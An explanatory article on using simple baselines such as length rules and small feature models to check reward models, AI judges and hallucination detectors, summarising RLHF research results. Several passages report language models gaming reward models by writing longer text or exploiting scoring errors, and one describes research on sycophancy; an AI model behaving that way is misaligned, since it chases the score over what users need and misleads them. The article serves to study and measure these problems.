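# Simple baselines as checks on reward models and AI judges

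## What are reward models, AI judges and simple baselines?

A reward model is trained on records of which responses people preferred, and it gives a response a numerical score. An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade a response, or to choose the better of two. Developers use both because much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key, and paying people to read every response is slow and expensive. A program can check a sum, for example, but not whether a letter of apology strikes the right tone. The term "learned evaluator" covers reward models, AI judges and other trained scorers.

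A simple baseline is a scoring rule that a person can read in full and apply with almost no computation, such as "pick the longer response". Researchers compare learned evaluators with such rules to see how much the added complexity helps.

### From preference data to a reward model

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one somebody chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on 21 language models. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a current source. The participant preferred GPT-4's response.

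Presumably that was because Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma in 2018. But the preferred response is also longer and more careful in tone, and the label doesn't record the reason for the choice. A rule that picks the response with more words would have got this pair right without any information about South Africa.

The choices need not come from paid annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets that get their preferences from different sources. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them under an instruction to be unhelpful, so the label comes from the instruction rather than a person's choice.

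Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to turn such data into a reward model. Developers start from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. They add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. To fit that number to the choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

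P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A in 73% of such cases. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. This is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

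The formula also shows that a reward model is closely related to much simpler tools. Liu and colleagues note that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. With LLaMA 7B, a language model of modest size, the features are the 4,096 numbers in the model's representation, few of which anyone could name. Applying the same procedure to five features that a person can name, such as the word count and the number of headings, yields a simple baseline.

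### How an AI judge works

An AI judge does not need the training step. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of answer that a judge can be prompted to give: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two responses, or a selection from several options. Yes-or-no questions make up a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the judge checks separately. A formula then combines the results into one score.

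Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for GPT-4 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that became a common pattern. For a comparison, the prompt contains the user's question, both responses and a list of criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The judge is told to ignore the responses' length and order, and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. For single grading, the prompt contains one response, and the judge rates it from 1 to 10.

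Telling a judge to ignore something does not guarantee that it will. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict in 65% of cases. Their remedy was to count a win only if the same response won in both orders. For mathematics questions, they added a reference solution to the prompt. In 20 trials with ten questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the default prompt and 3 times with the reference. These results are for 2023 models, but swapping the order and supplying a reference are still sensible precautions.

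The two kinds of evaluator overlap. Some developers train language models specifically to judge, and use their verdicts in place of a reward model's scores. Lambert calls these models generative reward models.

### What the scores are for

Reward models got their name from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards whatever scored well. The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, however, and a model that pursues the estimate without restraint can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

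objective = average score − τ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For a single sampled response, one can estimate the term as the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues set τ to 0.04, so a response that training has made a hundred times more likely loses 0.04 × ln 100, or about 0.18 points of score.

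In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one the evaluator scores highest. The model's weights don't change. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger N makes the pool more likely to contain a strong response, but also more likely to contain one that exploits an error in the reward model.

Data filtering applies the same selection to training data. In one version, called rejection sampling, developers generate many responses per prompt, keep those with the highest scores, and train the model on them. Successful cases have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, according to Lambert.

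Leaderboards use evaluators to rank whole systems. AlpacaEval gives each system the same 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares each response with a reference model's response. AlpacaEval's documentation calls this reference model, which is GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0, the "baseline". A simple baseline is different because it is compared with the judge, not with the systems the judge ranks.

### Accuracy, kappa and the human ceiling

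The most common measure of an evaluator is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it picks the response that the reference label marks as better. Random guessing would score 50% on average, so 70% is better than chance but may not be a good result.

Suppose an evaluator with billions of parameters picks the response people preferred in 700 of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 70%. If people preferred the longer response in 520 of those pairs, always picking the longer one scores 52%, and length alone cannot explain the evaluator's success. If they preferred the longer response in 690 pairs, the same rule scores 69%, and the evaluator is one percentage point more accurate than a word count.

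Real cases fall in between. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained reached 61.5% accuracy on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, while always picking the longer response scored 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%. The length rule alone therefore achieves 44% to 50% of the reward models' gain over chance. The reward models may have got the same pairs right for better reasons than length. But a reader who sees only "70%" would probably credit the Stack model with a 20-point gain over chance, when its gain over the length rule is 10.4 points.

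Two other measures are common. Where people and evaluators both give scores, researchers report a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Pearson's version measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores, and Spearman's compares only the rankings. For labels, Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

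Chance agreement here depends on how often each rater uses each label. If people find 90% of responses acceptable, an evaluator that calls everything acceptable will agree with them 90% of the time, but its kappa will be 0. For pairs in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a kappa of 0.40. Kappa can't replace a baseline because it corrects for blind guessing but not for shallow cues, which are surface properties that correlate with quality. For example, a length rule with 63% accuracy has a kappa of 0.26.

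100% accuracy is rarely the right target, because people disagree with one another. The human ceiling is how accurately another person predicts the reference label. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance.

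An evaluator can score above this ceiling without judging better than the people do. Suppose that each expert independently sides with the majority view on 90% of pairs. Two experts then agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while an evaluator that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen expert on 90%. The ceiling is therefore a rough guide, but it still helps in interpreting a score. An accuracy of 70% is close to the ceiling where people agree on 72% of pairs, and far below it where they agree on 95%. The skill score combines the floor and the ceiling by measuring the share of the distance from a baseline to the ceiling that an evaluator covers.

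### Kinds of simple baseline

The simplest baseline assigns scores at random or gives every response the same score. It tests whether the evaluator provides any useful signal. Lambert uses it in an exercise on rejection sampling with school mathematics problems. One run trains on the responses that the reward model ranks highest, and a matched run trains on randomly chosen ones. If the first run does no better, either the reward model or the pool of responses is providing no useful signal on those problems. A related test uses a "null model", which gives the same response to every instruction. Gu and colleagues cite work in which such a model achieved high win rates with several AI judges.

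The length rule always prefers the longer response, or always the shorter one if the researcher specifies that. It tests how strongly the labels correlate with length. It takes less work to run than any other rule that uses information about the response, so there is little reason to omit it.

Word matching counts the words or phrases that a response shares with a reference answer, or looks for words from a list. The standard scores for comparing a response with a reference are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. Zheng and colleagues considered them ineffective for open-ended questions, where good answers can share few words with any reference. If word matching performs about as well as a judge on a task, the task probably requires less understanding than its designers thought.

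A unit-weighted sum adds up several features with equal weights. The researcher first subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that word counts and heading counts are on the same scale, and then decides only whether each feature counts for or against the response. If length counts for a response and spelling mistakes count against it, a response that is 1.2 standard deviations above average in length and 0.5 above average in spelling mistakes gets 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. This tests whether knowing the right features and their direction is enough, without estimating weights. Equal weights often do about as well as estimated ones, and a separate theory addresses why.

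A fitted linear model uses the same kind of features but estimates their weights from preference data. Its accuracy shows how well a short list of readable properties can predict people's choices, and therefore how much the thousands of unnamed features in a reward model add. Like a reward model, it learns from data, so it needs to be tested on pairs it wasn't fitted on.

Unlike the other baselines, a partial-input baseline can be as large and opaque as the evaluator it checks. It counts as a baseline because the researcher withholds information that the task should require, most often the question. An evaluator that can pick the better answer without seeing the question must be relying on something in the answers alone. Researchers use its accuracy to test whether the benchmark measures what it should.

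### A rival or a check

Researchers use these baselines for two different purposes, and a result that settles one may leave the other open.

As a rival, the baseline is a possible replacement for the learned evaluator, so its accuracy, cost and behaviour in use all matter. AlpacaEval's software compares judges by agreement with humans, speed and price. A length rule that matches a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs could still be a terrible training signal, because a language model can raise its score under that rule indefinitely by writing more. Liu and colleagues stress that, for learned evaluators too, accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee good results once a model starts optimising against the score.

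A baseline used as a check does not have to be useful for anything else. A high score for a crude rule is a warning of two possible problems. The test may be weak, because its labels follow a shallow cue so closely that its scores do not separate good evaluators from bad ones. Or the evaluator may be weak, because it relies on that cue too. Overall accuracy is not enough to distinguish these problems. In the earlier example, the length rule gets 690 of 1,000 pairs right. One evaluator might get 700 right by judging all of those 690 correctly but only 10 of the other 310. Another might get 700 right by judging 70% of each group correctly, which is 483 of the 690 and 217 of the 310. The 310 pairs in which the longer response is worse are a conflict set, where the first evaluator scores 3% and the second scores 70%.

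## How often does response length alone match a learned evaluator?

This question came up in automated essay scoring long before it did with chatbots. In 2014 the writing researcher Les Perelman argued that essay-scoring programs were largely counting words. Stronger writers probably write more in a timed exam, so a word count could agree with human graders fairly often even though it ignores content, until students learned to pad their essays.

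Whether length alone matches a reward model or AI judge depends on the data. In 2023, training on length alone worked about as well as training on a learned reward. On several benchmarks in use in 2026, a length rule does no better than chance. Length can also nearly match a learned detector of false statements, but in that case longer answers are worse.

### Training a model on nothing but length

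Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of RLHF a length-only reward could reproduce. They started from versions of Llama-7B that could already follow instructions, and trained them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). For each of their three datasets, one run used a learned reward model. Another run replaced it with this formula:

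R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the length of the response in tokens (words or pieces of words), and L is the target length, which is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a response of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, one of 78 tokens gets 0.5, and one of 312 tokens gets 0. The formula therefore favours longer responses only up to the target length, and it ignores both the question and the content of the response.

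A third method, which involved no training, sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. AI judges compared each method's responses with the starting model's on 500 new prompts per dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |
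| Average tokens, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Average tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |

The win rates for the two rewards differ by only one or two percentage points. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 58% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this test cannot tell the two rewards apart.

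The token counts show that length alone doesn't explain which responses win. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward wrote about half as much as the model trained with the learned reward, and won almost as often. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight responses were longer than those from length-only training but did about as well as the starting model's, so length-only training must have changed something besides length.

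Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why rewarding length alone works. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it, and a more descriptive response may reach the target length with a smaller penalty. This fits their results without the penalty, where the length-only win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD, although the responses grew longer. The win rate barely changed on Stack. The learned reward model therefore added little beyond a target length and a KL penalty.

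The main weakness is that all these win rates come from AI judges, a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models of the time. Such judges may favour length themselves, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and AlpacaEval has since added a statistical correction for it. The longest-of-eight responses did poorly, which limits this worry, since judges with a strong bias towards length should have rated those highly too. But the experiment had no human ratings, and people might have noticed improvements from the learned reward that the judges missed.

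### How much of the reward gain was length?

Win rates depend on the judges, but Singhal and colleagues also ran an analysis that uses only the reward model's scores. They grouped responses from before and after training into length buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average score rose within each bucket. They then averaged these increases, giving more weight to buckets with more responses. This average, called the non-length reward gain, is the improvement in score among responses of similar length.

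Suppose short responses always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If training increases the share of long responses from 20% to 80%, the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The average score within each length bucket stays the same, so the non-length gain is zero.

On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 in training, and only 2% of that gain was not explained by longer responses. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's starting model already wrote responses close to the length limit, so it had less room to raise its score by writing more.

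The shares for WebGPT and Stack are less certain because the trained models wrote so much more than the starting models that few buckets contained responses from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The WebGPT share rose to 15%, still a small part of the gain, and the shares on Stack and RLCD were 57% and 19%. The buckets separate gains that came with length from the rest, but they can't be used to tell which of the length-related gains were deserved, since a longer response may contain more useful information.

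### Did the reward models need length?

The length rule came less close to the reward models on the preference data itself, where it beat chance by at most half as much as they did. The reward models had clearly learned something besides length, at least on Stack and RLCD.

The reward models still relied heavily on length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the models' confidence on individual training pairs, which was low for most pairs. When a model was confident but wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher.

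Some of this reliance on length was unnecessary. In one variant, Singhal and colleagues added training pairs in which a poor answer to the right question is preferred to a good answer to a different question. The correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, while accuracy stayed at 80% on RLCD and rose slightly on the other two datasets.

In another variant, they discarded pairs until the longer response was preferred in half of those remaining. Accuracy fell by seven to nine percentage points, to 52.6% on WebGPT (barely above chance), 61.9% on Stack and 73.1% on RLCD. Having less training data may explain part of the drop. A language model trained with the balanced Stack reward wrote shorter responses than the starting model (148 tokens against 203), and the AI judges preferred them to the standard run's responses 57% of the time. This was an early case of training that improved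 quality without making responses longer.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in a reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless behaviour. Among 4,000 outputs, longer ones tended to get higher scores. But the direction of the correlation depends on what the labels measure. Refusals, for example, are usually both short and harmless. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness alone, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training a language model with it did not make responses longer.

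### Newer reward models and benchmarks

Those were small models on 2023 data. A more recent reward model depends less on length. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a training dataset by having GPT-4o write several responses to each of many difficult prompts and keeping the one that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, scored highest. In a check on 5,000 prompts with five candidates each, the reward model chose the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length and score were unrelated.

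The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, so length accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores. Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right. The figure isn't strictly comparable with the 2023 correlations, because those compare responses to the same prompt and this one pools all prompts. All the candidates also came from one model, so they probably varied less in length than responses from different systems would. The check has no independent measure of quality, so the excess over 20% may reflect a bias, or the longest answer may often have been the best.

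*CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) includes a baseline that picks the longer response. It reports that this rule does worse than random choice on every benchmark in the study, because the correct response is more often the shorter one. One of these benchmarks is RewardBench 2, where the evaluator must usually find the single correct response among four, so random choice scores 25% (*RewardBench 2*, 2025).

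Beating a length rule on these benchmarks is very weak evidence of an evaluator's quality. The learned evaluator in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, which compares numerical representations of texts, scored 54.9% on RewardBench and 35.1% on RewardBench 2, above both chance and the length rule. But it scored 50.8% on RM-Bench and 47.5% on JudgeBench, results indistinguishable from chance.

JudgeBench's design balances response length by taking both responses in a pair, one correct and one incorrect, from the same language model. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that the correct responses average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.

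Balanced data also make it easy to see whether a judge favours longer responses. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) groups 1,500 RewardBench pairs by the relative length of their two responses. The longer response is the preferred one in 49.9% of the 1,135 pairs whose lengths differ by more than about 15%, and GPT-6, an OpenAI model, picked the longer one in 49.4% of them. Across the length bands combined, GPT-6 was about 92% accurate when the longer response was worse and about 91% accurate when it was better. The first group is a conflict set for length, so a judge that relied on length would have done noticeably worse on it. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 chose the longer response in 50.8% of the 181 pairs with different lengths.

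Not every new benchmark has this balance. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, collected responses of at least 200 tokens, and the preferred ones are longer on average in all five categories. The size of the gap varies with how the labels came about:

| Category | Preferred (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Difference | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% | AI judges |
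| Answers from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 55% | AI judges |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% | AI judges |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% | AI judges |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% | Check of the solution |

Huang and colleagues argue that this need not be a bias, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer responses often contain more useful information. Stronger models also wrote many of the preferred responses. Both points are reasonable, but the pattern would look the same if the AI judges that supplied the labels had favoured length. Averages do not show how often the longest response in a group is the preferred one, so any report of a reward model's score on this benchmark should include the score from always choosing the longest response.

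### Detecting false answers

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucination detectors score how likely each answer is to contain one. For this task, the useful length rule treats longer answers as more suspect, which is the reverse of the usual rule.

Researchers usually measure detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). The curve plots the share of false answers caught against the share of true answers wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging an answer moves from strict to lenient. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, a random one has 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means that true answers tend to score higher than false ones.

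For example, suppose two false answers have 60 and 30 words, and two true answers have 40 and 10. The false answer is longer in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so length has an AUC of 0.75. AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two answers in a pair usually respond to different questions.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares length with established detectors on short factual questions from three datasets. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote the answers, and GPT-4o mini labelled them. The average AUCs were:

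| Method | Llama answers | Mistral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across several answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a response is under the model's own probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. Eigenscore and eRank measure patterns in the model's internal representations.

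For Mistral, the average length of several answers beats four of the five detectors. But the best detector beats the best length measure on average for both models, and in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The best length measure differs between the two models, so a user would have to know in advance which to choose. The two stronger length measures require several answers to each question, so they take much more compute than a word count. The simplest measure, the length of one answer, comes last for Llama.

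The same study finds that some detectors' scores follow length closely. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that such methods may mainly be detecting length. One objection is that false answers really are longer, so any good detector's scores should correlate somewhat with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests this for a detector based on the model's confidence at the first token of its answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16, and it shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 after adjustment for whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, more of the correlation remained after the adjustment, up to −0.18.

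That objection doesn't hold for Eigenscore, whose correlation with length is above 0.8. If correctness were the only link between two measures, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with correctness. With AUCs around 0.7, those correlations would each be roughly 0.3, and their product about 0.1. Eigenscore's correlation with length must therefore come mostly from some more direct link between the two.

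### Differences between questions

Part of the reason longer answers are false more often may be that they have more sentences that could be wrong. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, a two-sentence answer contains at least one error about 10% of the time, and a twenty-sentence answer about 64% of the time. Length can then predict which answers contain an error, but not which of their claims is wrong.

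Another reason is that some questions call for longer answers and are also harder. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave 856 chest X-rays to six AI models that process images and text. In separate questions about each X-ray, they asked the models to describe all findings, to list conditions that could explain the image (a differential diagnosis), and to say whether a specific finding was present. Responses with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for the others.

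A statistical model that used only length had an AUC of 0.843. Adding the AI model's stated confidence, question type and case complexity raised the AUC to just 0.858, so Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk.

The results are much weaker when each kind of question is taken separately. Length had an AUC of 0.789 for differential diagnoses and 0.645 for descriptions. For questions about a specific finding, where answers were short, it was 0.449, slightly worse than chance.

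Much of the overall figure therefore reflects the kind of question asked. On average across the six models, 95% of differential diagnoses contained a hallucination, as did 87% of descriptions, but only 33% of answers about a specific finding. These rates imply that a partial-input baseline that ranked responses only by the kind of question would have an AUC of about 0.84, the same as the length-only model.

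Wang and Li report an AUC of 0.782 for raw length but 0.843 for a logistic model with length as its only input, an unexplained discrepancy. Such a model normally ranks responses in the same order as length does, so the two figures should be nearly equal.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a dataset with widely varying response lengths. For one model, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth. Within each fifth, however, the average AUC of length was only 0.54 to 0.57, so length gave little help in choosing between two responses of similar length.

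Length can help distinguish true answers from false ones even when both respond to the same question. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, each pairing a true answer with a false one for the same question and source text. The false answers average 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0. Every false answer has at least 28 words, while half of the true ones have 25 or fewer. A rule that flags every answer of 28 words or more as false would therefore catch all the false answers and clear at least half of the true ones, for an accuracy of at least 75%. The gap may partly reflect how the dataset's makers produced the false answers. Whatever its cause, 75% accuracy on these pairs would not show that a detector does more than count words.

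### Detectors that work at equal length

Researchers can remove the advantage of length by comparing only answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does this for language model answers based on retrieved documents. After matching, the AUC of length alone was between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, so length cannot explain the hallucination detectors' results on the matched answers.

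A hallucination detector for AI agents is the clearest case in which length does not explain most of a learned evaluator's performance. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studies tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to do things like book a flight. A call counts as a hallucination if the agent fills in a detail that the user never gave, such as a travel date. The detector is a small trained add-on that reads the agent's internal representations as the agent writes the command. The paper compares it with an AI judge of similar size, trained on the same examples, and splits the calls into four equal groups by length.

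| Length of call (characters) | Share with hallucination | AUC, detector | AUC, trained AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

Longer calls were more often wrong here too, so a length rule would probably have beaten chance on the full set. But lengths varied little within each of the first three groups, and the detector's AUC was at least 0.965 in each. Lengths varied much more in the longest group. Among its longest calls, those with at least 292 characters, the AUC fell to 0.865 for the detector and 0.803 for the judge. There were only 31 of these calls, so neither the fall nor the difference between the detector and the judge is certain.

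## Can a short list of readable features predict preferences as well as a large model?

A length rule doesn't account for whether a response is true, relevant or polite. A fitted linear model can combine a few such properties, and the best result comes within a percentage point of a large reward model. But in that study, as in most of the successful ones, a language model read the responses and scored the features, and only the step that combined the scores was simple. Features that an ordinary program can compute have predicted preferences less well.

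### From features to a prediction

Researchers name the features and score both responses in each pair on each feature. They then fit a logistic regression to the score differences and test it on held-out pairs.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, give an example with enough numbers to follow the arithmetic. A user asks what one can create with Java programming. Response A explains that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer. Response B is the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored each response on 13 features, and the researchers standardized the scores. These are the three features with the largest weights:

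| Feature | Response A | Response B | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |

The last column adds up to about 0.83. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a lead of 0.83 into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.83)), or about 70%, that people prefer A. The full model adds the other features in the same way. The table shows that factuality contributed most to this prediction, which a reward model's single score would not reveal.

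### 23 features against 52 billion parameters

The result that comes closest to matching a large reward model is from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines whether people's choices reward sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. It uses 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between assistant responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. Each feature got a value of +1 or −1 depending on which response had more of it, or 0 if neither did.

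The logistic regression on these 23 values predicted the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, had reached about 72%.

No single feature had a large effect. The strongest moved the predicted probability from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Five features of that strength favouring the same response would have a combined weight of 1.2, giving a probability of 77%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also counted in a response's favour. The researchers could not have learned either of these things from the reward model's accuracy alone.

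The two percentages are only loosely comparable. The 72% comes from an earlier paper, so the figures may be based on different test pairs. GPT-4 was also a much more capable language model than the one behind the 2022 reward model. The result therefore compares a newer model's reading of the responses, combined with 23 weights, to an older model that predicted preferences on its own. A comparison with GPT-4 choosing the better response directly would have been more informative.

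### One language model used in two ways

Go and colleagues removed that difference in capability. They trained a standard reward model from Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and compared it with a feature model whose feature scores also came from Flan-T5-XL. The feature model had only 14 fitted weights, one for each of the 13 features and one for length. The data came from HH-RLHF and from SHP, a set of human-written Reddit answers that users had voted on.

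Each evaluator then picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compared the pick with a response chosen at random from the same 16. The table gives standard errors in brackets. The GPT-3.5 version ran only once, so it has no standard error.

| Evaluator | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% (3.4) | 58.0% (4.5) |
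| Standard reward model from Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% (3.0) | 56.4% (3.7) |

On HH-RLHF, the feature model's lead over the standard reward model is 15 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP, the lead is under two points and could easily be due to chance. Claude 2 did not score the features, which was a sensible precaution, but language models may still share preferences that people don't have, and no human ratings were available to check this.

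The feature model also needed less data to give consistent scores. Go and colleagues fitted pairs of models on separate halves of the training set and checked whether the two gave similar scores to the responses that one of them ranked highest. The feature models agreed well once each had about 500 training examples, while the standard reward models were still inconsistent after 10,000, as one would expect given that the feature model fits 14 numbers and the standard models fit billions.

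Win rates also rose steadily as the Flan-T5 model that scored the features grew from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, although the method of weighing the features stayed the same. Much of the feature model's success therefore depended on how well a language model could answer questions such as "is this factual?".

### Finding the features automatically

Go and colleagues chose their features by hand. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. GPT-4o compared texts and proposed features, and clustering removed near-duplicates. The software then built a list by repeatedly adding the feature whose description most helped a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the original texts. To find the features, the researchers used 1,000 preferred responses from each dataset and no rejected ones. GPT-4 then rated responses on the selected features, and a regression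 weighted the ratings.

Accuracy rose as the automatically discovered list grew longer. On HH-RLHF it was 63.6% with 5 features, 65.5% with 14 and 68.1% with 50, compared with 68.9% for the 14 features of Go and colleagues. On SHP the same list lengths gave 61.9%, 65.8% and 67.9%, compared with 65.9% for Go and colleagues' features. Automatic discovery can therefore roughly match an expert's list, although it may need more features. These results don't show how either kind of list would compare with a standard reward model.

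More accurate models also did not always select better responses. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 features raised accuracy by two points, but the win rate of the responses the model selected fell from 68.5% to 55%.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compare how well readable features and a reward model predict preferences on seven datasets. For each pair of responses, they subtract one response's embedding, the long list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features, on these differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at examples and writes a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", and another language model checks the description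 on new pairs.

A regression on these features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained from Llama-3.2-3B. The features therefore captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, which is a large share for four active features, though the missing third is substantial. Most of the shortfall came from the embeddings. The features kept 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over chance, so the embeddings' own AUC was only about 0.70.

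Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The reward model's lead would probably be larger if those questions were included.

There is some evidence that the features reflect people's actual reasons. In one dataset, annotators explained some of their choices in writing. In 60% of 5,000 cases, at least one of a pair's active features matched the explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

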